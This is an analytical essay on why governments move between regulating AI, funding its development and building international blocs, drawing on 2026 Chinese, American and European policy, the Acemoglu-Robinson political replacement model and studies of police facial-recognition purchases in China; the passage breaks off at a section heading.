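# When a government turns from regulating AI at home to developing it and building alliances

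## Regulation, development and bloc-building: what counts as a shift

Governments respond to artificial intelligence by limiting what people may do with it at home, putting money and effort into improving their own country's AI, and drawing other states towards their technology. Most governments with an AI policy do some of each, and the balance changes over time. The European Union, for example, passed a broad law, the AI Act, but decided in July 2026 to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. By then, the European Commission had announced InvestAI, a €20 billion programme for very large training centres, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes as part of a bid to compete at the frontier.

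To explain why a government shifts from writing rules for AI to building AI and recruiting partners, we need a way to recognise the shift. The European case shows why this is difficult. The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, weeks after the postponement of another part of the law, and an observer could cite either event as evidence of the trend.

### Three activities that overlap

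Domestic regulation here means binding or supervised limits that a government puts on building, releasing or using AI within its own territory. Development policy is government action meant to make a country's AI more capable or more widely used, such as funding, government purchases or relief from rules. Bloc-building means a government tying other states to its own AI technology, supply chain, rules or institutions.

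Many measures belong to two of the three activities, regulation, development and bloc-building, at once. The three therefore cannot be arranged on a line from caution to ambition, and a government can move towards one without leaving another.

Rules can help an industry grow. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) cites an official of China's industry ministry who presented those standards as a way to steer the sector towards orderly development. A technical standard restricts what a firm may build, but it also helps customers know what they are buying and lets one firm's product work with another's. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues describe recent revisions to Chinese competition law that treat data, algorithms and platform rules as sources of market power, with the aim of keeping many companies competing. These revisions constrain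 large platforms but also serve as industrial policy for their smaller rivals.

Development policy can also build a bloc. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in July 2026 that the country's leaders protect this practice because it brings foreign users onto Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. If Schaefer is right, spending on these models at home also increases China's influence abroad at little extra cost.

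Export controls, a state's legal limits on selling a technology abroad, are both a form of regulation and a way to build a bloc. They bind domestic firms, and the AI Now Institute reports that Oracle and Nvidia, the leading chip company, were unhappy with American controls on chip sales. But their target is a foreign state, and because they divide countries into those that may buy and those that may not, they can hold a bloc together. The rules that the Trump administration issued in November 2026 go further. Chan (2026) explains in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Chinese firms had been getting round earlier controls by renting computing power over the internet, and that the new rules restrict their access to data centres in third countries.

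A single export control can serve conflicting aims. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department opened a path for sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, on condition that the American government received a share of the revenue. Fudan University relays a Reuters report that the department approved about ten Chinese companies, each for up to 75,000 chips. These capped sales suggest that the government wanted both to trade and to limit China's access to the chips. One country's outward regulation also encourages another's development policy. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the tighter curbs to hurt Chinese laboratories in the short term and to strengthen the case for Chinese chips.

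A policy shift is a lasting change in whether a government puts regulation, development or bloc-building first when they conflict. It should be visible in budgets, law and the agencies in charge. Counting regulations or adding up subsidies cannot identify a shift, because both totals can rise together.

### Models, chips and rulers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Training and running one takes computing power ("compute"), mostly from advanced chips. Few companies can supply the best chips, which makes these chips a chokepoint, meaning an input that suppliers or their governments can deny to others. Firms that cannot get the best chips can try to link many other chips together. Huawei designed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD to link up to 8,192 of its own processors into one logical machine, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from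 WAIC 2026*. Scarcity also matters for regulation, because laboratories need the same chips for safety evaluation as for training.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can download, modify and run it. The training data may stay private. Once copies circulate, the developer's government has little control over them, so open release appeals to officials who want foreign users but worries those who want control.

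In late 2026 American companies build the strongest models and Chinese companies the strongest open-weight ones. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Their count leaves out American developers that keep their large models closed, so it measures openness more than strength.

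The American and Chinese AI industries are also structured differently. On 30 June 2026 the ten largest companies on American stock markets, all technology firms with major stakes in AI, accounted for 34% of the value of all listed American shares. The US government works largely through contracts with such firms and exemptions for them. The Chinese government directs more of the investment itself, through state-owned enterprises and public funds, and spreads it over more competitors. An American policy shift may therefore appear first in how the government treats a few companies, while a Chinese one is more likely to appear in plans, public funds and enforcement.

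Chips are the weak point on the Chinese side. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned that the November rules could delay or shrink their expansion. Spending has not slowed yet. Chan puts Alibaba's capital expenditure for July to September at 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion), up 60% in the quarter.

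Analysts have to distinguish dangers to a state from dangers to its regime, the people and institutions that hold power in it, because the two can have different interests and officials seldom separate them in public. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Chen put political security first, and warned that a convincing fake recording or video of a senior leader could spread fast and set off unrest. That is mainly a danger to the regime, whereas falling behind a rival's armed forces for lack of chips would endanger the state, whoever governed it.

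### How to tell a shift from a speech

The easiest sign of a shift to observe is which ministry leads. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, sorts the Chinese bureaucracy into a "control" side and a "speed" side. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration, which supervises online content and algorithms, on the control side, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the industry ministry on the speed side. Lee rightly calls this division imperfect. The industry ministry jointly issued the rules on labelling AI-made content, the Cyberspace Administration supervises the body behind the national safety framework, and all these institutions answer to the same Party leadership. An agency's involvement in a policy is therefore weak evidence of a shift. Its power to block other agencies would be better evidence,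 but outsiders rarely see it used.

A shift is harder to fake when someone has committed money to it. The roughly €110 billion for French AI that President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2025 was a total of investment pledges. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 carries more weight than a pledge because, as Jernite and colleagues explain, a new planning law requires the central government to prioritize the plan's major projects when it allocates funds.

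Rules that a government delays or waives can show what it is willing to give up. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese officials drafted a regulation requiring all training data to comply with the state's information controls. This would have set companies back by months, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star. The final version of July 2023 applied the controls only to what a system produces for the general public. Officials dropped the requirement that most burdened the industry while keeping the censorship they cared about most. The same article also describes regulators becoming more cautious. In March 2025, as carmakers were preparing to mass-produce vehicles for more autonomous driving, three students died in a crash involving Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals. A delay alone is weaker evidence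 of a government's priorities. The European postponement, for example, may reflect a turn towards development, or only the time that companies need to prepare.

Promises to partners should also carry less weight as evidence of a shift. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, joint application centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, was also launched at the conference, and Asia Times reports that 28 countries formed AI partnerships with China there. The promises in the speech were modest compared with shared data centres or common legal rules, which would commit a state for years. A state can accept training and a weather system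 and still buy its chips elsewhere.

A change counts as a shift if it survives a conflict between aims. American chip policy in 2026 does not meet that test. In January, Trivium China (2026) read the approval of H200 sales as part of a broader American effort not to upset a trade truce. By November, the same administration was closing off the rented computing power on which Chinese firms had relied. Either decision on its own would have looked like a new direction. Chinese policy on the same chips has also swung. The government appeared to approve H200 imports in January, but by July Schaefer was describing a hard line against Nvidia chips, which puts self-reliance above computing power that Chinese laboratories could have used immediately.

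Rhetoric can change a great deal while none of this does. Before meeting Xi in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". During the visit, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The two governments then agreed, by the White House's account, to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China. The channel might matter in a crisis if it works, but agreeing to it moved no money and waived no rules.

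### Xi Jinping's instruction of January 2026

A leader's speech can still matter in China, where every ministry answers to the Party centre and officials treat the leader's words as guidance. On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. According to The Star, he told them that China was on the cusp of an "epoch-making" technological revolution and that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but warned that it must not "spiral out of control". The article also describes the government's wider demand that companies move fast while obeying a growing set of rules. The speech could be read as a turn towards development or a return to regulation.

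The wording of Xi's remarks on AI is less certain than the headlines suggest. *Good start for new five-year plan stressed* (Cao, 2026) shows that the meeting's theme was the new five-year plan, not AI. The AI passage became public four days later, according to a Trivium China note of 26 January. The state-media account quotes Xi's comparison with the steam engine but paraphrases the warning about loss of control. The text that the Party journal *Qiushi* printed at the end of April, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026), is milder still. In it, Xi speaks of "latent dangers" that accompany the benefits of AI and asks officials both to use the opportunity and to strengthen governance, but the phrase about control is absent. He does warn against rushing headlong into new industries, but his worry there is waste and the neglect of older industries.

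The phrase does occur in a speech Xi gave ten days later to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) named "technology out of control" among the risks that regulators should prepare for. The subject was future industries, including quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. The same speech called for extraordinary measures to break foreign chokepoints, more public investment, and oversight that keeps industry both lively and well managed. This time the phrase is missing from the official summary that state media released at the time, translated in CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调*, which mentions only "related risks". A theory built on the presence or absence of one phrase therefore rests partly on editors' choices.

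The pairing of ambition and caution was not new either. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for superiority in AI as well as new laws and risk monitoring, according to a state-media summary translated by CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that both tendencies grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with heavier investment and more concrete talk of catastrophic risk.

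The other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Premier Li Qiang called for a comprehensive push in AI innovation, industrial growth and application at a study session of the State Council, China's cabinet (China's State Council, 2026). The government's "AI+" programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Over the same months, regulation grew stricter. Mills reports penalties for apps that broke the labelling rules, and a new safety framework in September that covers AI agents and open-source models. According to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models in July. Chinese companies have had to give regulators details of their algorithms since 2022, so a report cited in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application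 and regulation* (2026) oversimplifies the past when it describes a move away from a sole focus on development.

Observers disagree about the purpose of the caution. Schaefer reads the July speech as putting stability ahead of near-term gains and preferring long-term development to a race for the best frontier model. Lee thinks the Party treats security as the political condition for moving fast, so the two don't really conflict. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and "out of control" could describe either an AI model its operators can't control or a society the Party can't control. Lee's reading better fits Chen Yixin's essay and the 2023 rules, in which officials made concessions on training data but not on what the public could read. It explains less well why the September framework addresses loss of control over AI and its use in biology,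 since those risks would matter under any government.

On the tests above, January 2026 was not a policy shift. The Chinese government was raising development and regulation together, as it had the year before, and Xi said nothing that ranked one above the other. A decision on open-weight models would be far better evidence of the government's priorities. Open release helps Chinese industry and wins foreign users, and Schaefer thought in July that stronger controls on it were possible. If the government restricted it on safety grounds, it would be putting regulation ahead of both development and bloc-building.

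### Explanations to test

There are several possible explanations for a shift. Rulers may be protecting their hold on office by backing technology that strengthens them and resisting technology that would help their opponents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, says economic growth is so important to the Party's legitimacy that the Party will not let AI rules become too burdensome. Alternatively, a government may fear attack or coercion by a state with better technology. A related but separate explanation is the government's belief about its own position. Whether or not anyone threatens them, leaders who think they are behind may drop rules to catch up, and leaders who think they are safely ahead may feel free to write rules.

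The capability itself could also explain the shift. A government has reason to own an AI system with military uses and to keep it from others, while a better translation program gives it no such reason. A government might also sincerely want restraint but refuse to go first. When several American AI leaders renewed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". That response could reflect distrust of a rival's motives as easily as indifference to the risk.

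China's drive for its own chips is poor evidence for choosing among these explanations, since nearly all of them predict it. Cases where their predictions differ are more useful. For example, a ruler might face a dangerous neighbour and also have opponents at home who would gain from a new technology. If the foreign threat matters most, the ruler will adopt the technology, but if staying in office matters most, the ruler may hold it back and accept a weaker state.

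## When rulers hold a technology back: a model of political survival

A ruler who keeps out a useful technology gives up tax revenue and military strength. Emperor Francis I of Austria nevertheless refused plans for a steam railway in the early nineteenth century because he feared it would bring revolution, and the empire's first line came only after his death in 1835. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) uses his case to illustrate the political replacement effect, which is rulers' reluctance to allow a technology that makes their own removal more likely. The paper's model predicts which rulers will block a technology and which will welcome it, using a single inequality that weighs a ruler's fear of losing power at home against threats from abroad. The paper is concerned with railways and factories, but a theory of AI policy needs the same comparison.

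### Who moves, and what they want

The model country has a ruler, citizens and an endless supply of possible new rulers. Its output depends on the state of technology, a term that here also covers institutions such as courts and property rights. The ruler lives on taxes, and can take only a fixed share of output, because beyond that point citizens would move their work into an informal economy. All rulers want as much income as possible over time, and they get nothing once they lose office. Each period runs in the same order:

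1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which would multiply output by α, a number above 1.
2. Chance settles how much output the country would lose by replacing the ruler.
3. The citizens keep the ruler or bring in a new one, whichever leaves them better off.
4. If there is a new ruler, that ruler makes a fresh decision about the technology.
5. Whoever now holds office collects the taxes.

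Adoption is free in the model. New rulers always adopt the technology because they have no established position to lose, and a planner who cared only about output would always adopt it too. A sitting ruler may block it, but only out of fear of losing power.

The model captures that fear in the cost of replacing the ruler. If the ruler has adopted the technology, this cost averages μ, the incumbency advantage. If not, it averages γμ, where γ is at least 1. A higher γ means that adoption erodes the ruler's position more. With γ = 3, a ruler who adopts keeps a third of the advantage that a ruler who refuses would have. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within ½ of its average, and it can be negative because a country may be better off without an incompetent ruler.

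The argument depends on γ exceeding 1, and Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why it might. A new technology may enrich the ruler's rivals, as industry enriched manufacturers who then used their money to contest power. It may also cause unrest in unfamiliar places. A ruler with limited troops stations them where revolts have happened before. When a technology creates winners and losers unpredictably, the same troops have to cover the whole country, so fewer are available wherever trouble breaks out. Finally, rulers who have survived so far are likely to suit existing conditions but may not suit new ones.

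### Why no one can buy the ruler off

If the technology makes the country richer, the winners could promise the ruler a pension larger than the lost taxes, and everybody would gain. But a ruler who has lost power can't make anyone pay the pension. Foreseeing this, the ruler refuses the bargain and the country stays poorer. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory test of this reasoning. The inability to make binding promises did prevent efficient bargains, and outcomes improved when participants had more ways to commit themselves.

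Institutions can supply part of the missing guarantee. In nineteenth-century Britain the House of Lords protected landowners' interests, and the landowners did not resist industrialisation even though it reduced the value of land. Acemoglu and Robinson use this case against the simpler theory that groups block a technology because it would cost them money. A group that expects to stay in power can tax the winners and recover its losses, so the loss of power should matter more than the loss of income. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) gives more weight to lost income. Where a government has no good way to tax the gains, the people who run it may resist a technology that hurts their businesses even if they are secure in office.

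### The condition for adoption

Citizens keep a ruler who has adopted the technology unless replacement would be an outright gain, which means a cost below zero. Given how the cost varies, the ruler's chance of staying is ½+μ. Citizens are harder on a ruler who has refused, because a successor would bring in the technology, which is worth α−1 to them. They replace the refuser whenever the cost is below that amount, so the chance of staying is ½+γμ−(α−1). A ruler who stays in office with the technology also collects α times as much tax. The ruler therefore adopts if

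αP[½+μ] ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)]

where P[h] is h with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1, since it stands for a probability. The left side is the value of adopting and the right side the value of blocking.

Suppose the technology raises output by a fifth (α = 1.2) and γ = 3. The table gives the results for three rulers who differ only in their incumbency advantage.

| μ | Chance of staying after adopting | Chance of staying after blocking | Left side | Right side | Decision |
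|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 0.66 | 0.45 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 1.08 | 1 | Adopts |

The ruler with almost no advantage (μ = 0.05) has little for the technology to erode. Refusing it would anger citizens who can easily find someone else, so adopting it makes this ruler safer as well as richer. At μ = 0.2, refusing makes the ruler almost impossible to remove, while adopting adds twenty percentage points to the risk of removal, which a fifth more revenue does not make up for. The ruler at μ = 0.4 also takes a risk by adopting, but a smaller one, because this ruler's advantage without the technology is more than enough for complete safety and the technology mostly erodes the excess. With these values of α and γ, rulers block the technology when μ is between one sixth and one third.

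The model predicts that rulers adopt a technology when they face strong competition or when nobody can threaten them, and block it when they are safe for now but not safe enough to absorb a shock. Adoption therefore doesn't rise steadily from dictatorship to democracy. Navarra (2012), in *Testing the political replacement effect*, looked for this pattern in 102 countries between 1980 and 2005 and reported strong support for it. However, the study measured market-oriented reform rather than technology adoption. The model treats the two alike, but a government can halt a privatisation by not passing a law, whereas keeping out software that people can download takes continuous effort.

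A ruler's patience does not affect this condition, because the gain and the danger of removal come in the same period. In Acemoglu's 2025 restatement, the ruler gains at once but may lose power in the next period. Suppose the ruler's income per period is 1 without the technology, 1.2 with it, and 0.5 for ever after losing power, and that adoption carries a 40% chance of that loss. The ruler then blocks the technology if they value income in the next period at more than about 71% of the same income now. Patient rulers are usually more willing to invest, but here they are more likely to block. A party that plans to rule for decades therefore has more reason to fear a destabilising technology than a president who must leave in two years.

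### What office is worth, and what a neighbour might do

So far the model has treated taxes as the ruler's only reward. Office often also brings income from land, minerals or protected monopolies, and this income does not grow when technology improves. Acemoglu and Robinson give the rents of landed elites as the example in the 2006 published version of their article. Such rents give a ruler more reason to block a technology, because adopting it puts the rents at risk without increasing them.

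A ruler with μ = 0.15 would narrowly adopt if taxes were all that mattered (0.78 against 0.75). But this ruler has a 65% chance of keeping office, and the rents that come with it, after adopting and a 75% chance after blocking. The ruler therefore blocks once the rents are worth more than 30% of the tax income expected under the old technology, counting future periods for both. A skilled workforce favors adoption because it makes the new technology more productive and so raises taxes relative to rents. Blocking of this kind can also end over time, because rulers sometimes fall, their successors adopt, and the old rents matter less as output grows.

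An external threat, the danger of attack or coercion by another state, gives the ruler a second way to lose office. In the model a foreign state may invade, and it is more likely to win if its technology is better. The severity of the threat is φ, and δ is the rival's technology relative to the ruler's own. The chance of escaping conquest is P[α/(φδ)] for a ruler who adopts and P[1/(φδ)] for one who doesn't. Each side of the condition is multiplied by the matching chance:

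αP[½+μ]P[α/(φδ)] ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)]P[1/(φδ)]

With φδ = 1.5, a ruler escapes conquest 80% of the time after adopting and 67% of the time after blocking. For the half-secure ruler at μ = 0.2, the adopting side of the comparison falls from 0.84 to 0.672 and the blocking side from 0.90 to 0.60. This ruler blocked before but now adopts, although the technology is just as dangerous at home. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret Russia's turn to railways after the Crimean War and the industrialisation of Meiji Japan this way.

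The model also limits how far a foreign threat can push a ruler to accept a new technology. Once φδ is greater than α, any further increase shrinks both sides of the comparison in the same proportion and leaves the decision unchanged. If γ is 5 and μ is 0.15, for example, the ruler blocks however dangerous the neighbour becomes. This is the ruler from the end of the previous section, who accepts a weaker state in order to keep office. A theory in which external threats always decide the outcome cannot account for such a ruler. The exact limit comes from the model's simple assumptions about how threats vary, but the reasoning is more general. A ruler who is likely to fall to an invader whatever happens has little to gain from a slightly better defence.

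### Finding the symbols in AI policy

To apply the model to AI, an analyst needs an observable measure of each variable. The gain, α, is what the government expects AI to add to output and therefore to its revenue. Official growth forecasts and adoption targets are better guides to it than AI benchmark results, because the ruler acts on expectations. The rival's relative technology, δ, is the easiest to measure, as the gap between the best models and chips at home and those abroad. The severity of the threat, φ, depends on factors that have little to do with AI, such as territorial disputes, alliances and the rival's past use of force. The same gap in chips should therefore worry a state with a hostile neighbour more than one under an ally's protection.

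Rents (R in the original notation) are the benefits of holding office that AI would not increase. Examples would include jobs in state enterprises that a ruling party gives to supporters, and the income of a protected state broadcaster. If AI made those jobs unnecessary, the model would predict that the officials who hand them out would resist it.

Incumbency advantage is harder to measure. A coalition with a majority of two seats has a low μ, and a party that has outlawed its rivals seems to have a high one. The rulers of the Ottoman Empire and imperial China also seemed completely entrenched, so under the model they should have welcomed industry, yet they resisted it. One of Acemoglu and Robinson's explanations is that γ was very high. Another is that the rulers were less secure than they looked, since Ottoman sultans were often deposed and sometimes killed. Either may be true, but an analyst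 who chooses μ and γ after seeing the outcome can fit the model to any case. With AI, analysts therefore have to estimate both from evidence such as election margins, purges and protests before they look at the policy.

Estimating the erosion parameter, γ, requires evidence about who gains from AI. γ is high if AI brings money or organising power to people outside the ruling group, or puts people out of work in previously quiet towns. It is close to 1 if the gains go to firms that depend on the state. The record of earlier economic change suggests that a low γ is common. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the political scientist José Kaire pointed out that many people 40 years ago expected open markets to push dictatorships towards democracy, and that dictatorships today are as repressive as ever. But under the model, the rulers with most to fear from open markets would have been the least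 likely to open them, so the experience of rulers who opened them and survived may understate the danger to the rest.

### Regulating is not blocking

In the model, a ruler either adopts a technology or refuses it, and hardly any government has refused AI. Most regulation sets conditions on a technology the government has already decided to allow. A critic could fairly say that a theory of why rulers blocked railways is no help in understanding rules on labelling or safety tests.

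But some rules change a technology's political effects, and the model can include those rules. In the earlier example of the half-secure ruler at μ = 0.2, the ruler's advantage is 0.6 without the technology and 0.2 after adoption. If the government first requires AI companies to register, filter political content and answer to a supervisor, and these rules let the ruler keep an advantage of 0.3 after adoption, the erosion parameter falls from 3 to 2. The two sides of the condition become 0.96 and 0.90, so the regulation leads the ruler to adopt the technology.

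Such rules usually reduce the gain from the technology, because filters slow products down and licences keep out new firms. The ruler in this example will accept them until the gain falls from 20% to about 17%, below which blocking becomes the better choice again. Acemoglu describes the same trade in his restatement, where elites accept a smaller gain in return for a lower risk of losing power. They might reduce that risk through surveillance or red tape, or by giving the new businesses to their own members, as in Egypt, where generals became business owners.

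In the model, a nervous government may tighten its political controls and then push AI development harder because the controls are in place. A shift toward development therefore doesn't have to begin with looser rules, contrary to the usual view. Tighter controls and a stronger push for development could appear in the same year, as they did in China in 2026. China's 2023 rules also fit the model, since their concessions to companies left the political controls in place.

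The argument applies only to rules that help a government stay in power. A requirement to test whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen protects the population but does little to keep the government in office. The European Union's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, don't make any government harder to remove either, at least not directly. When a government drops rules like these, it is giving up restraint for growth. If political survival drives policy, a government in a hurry will waive consumer and safety rules sooner than rules on political content. The political survival model is wrong about any government that waives the political rules first.

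Elected governments can also make a technology politically safer. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, treats worker protections and investment in skills as part of the politics of AI, alongside support for adoption. A government that guarantees retraining before it promotes automation may lose fewer votes when jobs disappear. The guarantee would lower γ much as content filters do for an autocrat, but it would also benefit the public.

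This argument is also hard to apply to China. The model offers at least four possible reasons why the Chinese government promotes AI: it is very secure, it expects a large gain, it fears a rival, or its rules have made AI politically safe. We can't tell which is right from adoption alone, but the timing of events is more informative. If the rules made adoption safe, we would expect the government to hold back each new kind of AI product until controls exist for it, and then release it quickly. If fear of a rival is the reason, we would expect the government to release products without waiting for the controls.

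### Wrong estimates and reluctant citizens

The model assumes that everyone knows α, but nobody knows it for AI, and even a modest error in estimating it can change a ruler's decision. The half-secure ruler, who blocks a technology that would raise output by 20%, adopts one that would raise it by 30%, because the two sides of the condition become 0.91 and 0.80. The larger gain brings in more tax and also makes citizens less forgiving of a ruler who blocks the technology. A government could therefore turn towards development because its officials have come to expect larger gains from the technology, even if its security at home and abroad hasn't changed.

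Expert opinion has moved in this way, including Acemoglu's. In 2023 he and Simon Johnson wrote that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to create mass joblessness, a passage that *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) quotes as an example of low expectations. By August 2026 Acemoglu was telling Fortune (2026) that frontier models were making genuine advances in coding and in scientific and mathematical discovery. Politicians may have raised their estimates earlier. *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (Irish Times, 2026) notes that technology executives have something to sell when they complain of slow adoption, and asks why so many political leaders share their impatience. The *World Development Report 2026* (2026) observes that governments increasingly see AI as a foundation of economic activity and social life.

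A defender of the model can answer that α should mean the gain the ruler expects. This preserves the inequality, but the model then needs a separate account of where that expectation comes from. An analyst who infers the expectation from the policy has not explained the policy, so the expectation must be established with evidence from before the decision, such as internal forecasts or budget assumptions.

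The model's assumptions about what citizens want are further from the facts. Its citizens always want the technology, so political competition always pushes a weak ruler towards adoption. *Meeting the Coming Wave* reviews research showing that real citizens have mixed opinions on AI. They hold views about the pace of technological change as well as about compensation for its losers, and some want it slower or more regulated. Under the model's assumption, a ruler with μ = 0.1 adopts, because 0.72 exceeds 0.60. If citizens are merely indifferent and don't punish a ruler for refusing, the right side rises to 0.80 and the same ruler blocks. If voters are hostile to the technology, political competition gives the ruler a reason to hold it back.

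The model therefore needs a serious correction for democracies, where an election can push AI policy in either direction, depending on what voters think AI will do for them. Its prediction for weak rulers still holds where people can see the benefits, such as a neighbouring country's cheaper medicine or faster growth. It is least reliable when the costs are local and the benefits go elsewhere, as when a data centre raises a town's electricity bills.

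### Whose survival?

The ruler in the model is one person with one aim, but a government is made up of people who can lose from a technology at different rates, and some of them can remove the leader. Sultan Selim III began a programme of military and fiscal reform in 1792, partly to meet the threat from Russia, which is how the model predicts a ruler will respond to an external threat. But other people's positions were also at stake. The janissaries, an established military corps, joined other powerful groups to oppose the programme, and in 1807 they deposed him with the approval of the chief religious judge.

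One way to repair the model is to let "the ruler" stand for the smallest group whose consent adoption requires. Policy would then depend heavily on the least secure member of that group. In China that could be a security agency that expects to be blamed for unrest, and in the United States a few senators from states where AI has eliminated jobs. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their model is incomplete on this point. The German landowners who stopped resisting industry in the 1850s were secure because they had formed a coalition with other groups, and the model does not explain how coalitions form.

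Myerson (2019) argues that leaders need supporters, who will work for them only if they trust the leader to reward them later. A leader with unlimited power is hard to trust because nothing prevents a broken promise, so limits on a leader's power can strengthen the leader. For AI policy, this suggests that a divided government may be able to compensate the losers more easily than a single ruler could, provided that some court or party body can enforce the bargain. A security ministry, for example, might drop its objections to a new technology in exchange for permanent authority to supervise it. Outsiders would see more regulation, but its purpose would be to hold together a coalition in favour of development.

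The assumption that matters most for AI is that γ is never below 1. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) supports it for authoritarian states, arguing that capable AI crosses borders easily and leaves them more exposed to hacking and misuse. Other work suggests the opposite. Beraja, Kao and colleagues argue that innovation and autocracy can reinforce each other when a technology strengthens the autocrat, though *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) limits this to governments that are good at extracting data. In the model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), AI lets elites change public opinion more easily. Carvalho warns that AI could eventually end elites' dependence on the population's labour. If a technology makes a ruler harder to remove, γ is below 1 and the condition for adoption holds at every level of μ. No ruler in the model would then have a reason to block it, and the half-secure rulers,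 who blocked the railways, would gain the most from it.

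## Whether AI strengthens or weakens the government in power

Explanations of AI policy based on political survival depend on whether AI adds to or reduces the advantage of those already in office. The best measurements come from Chinese police departments, but they cover facial recognition, which is much narrower than the general-purpose models that governments argued about in 2026. Other kinds of AI may have the opposite effect.

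### Police purchases and protests in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. It also uses data on the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms had registered with the industry ministry. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with those firms.

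Local officials bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area between a province and a county in size, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. Because fast-growing cities might have both more unrest and bigger police budgets, the researchers also looked at unrest predicted from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local crowd gathers, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. Weather-driven unrest had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

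Testing whether the purchases reduced later unrest is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that favours protest. Such weather generally led to more unrest, but a stock of police AI one standard deviation larger weakened the effect by about a quarter. A larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras weakened it by at least half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result is unlikely to arise merely because well-run cities buy more technology and have fewer protests.

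The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In two of the four versions that the researchers report, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Unlike the weather, the stock of police AI was not random, so something else about heavily equipped police forces could account for part of the effect.

The purchases also helped the industry. The researchers treated a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products (49%) than it otherwise would have, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. Contracts from other agencies in the same places had a smaller effect, and firms without contracts did not lose out. One likely reason for the gains is that police work gives a firm access to data that it can reuse in products for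 shops. Firms with these police contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting, though the researchers found only 176 export deals in the whole sample. Counts of registered software measure new products, most of them minor. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

The erosion parameter γ in Acemoglu and Robinson's model appears to be below 1 for police facial recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, supports this with different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and matched them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone did not reliably change a city's total. They reduced protests within about 200 metres in the most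 heavily watched places, and some of those protests may have moved a block or two away. *AI-tocracy* reports the same result for cameras alone. This agreement is encouraging, but the newer paper's city-level finding is a correlation and lacks the weather test used in *AI-tocracy*.

Incidents of public dissent in China have nevertheless risen overall as digital surveillance deepened, according to China Dissent Monitor counts cited in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Facial recognition may still make any one grievance less likely to bring out a crowd, while unpaid wages and seized land give people more reasons to protest. A government that buys the technology therefore can't assume that unrest will fall.

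### Why a chatbot may worry censors less than a viral post

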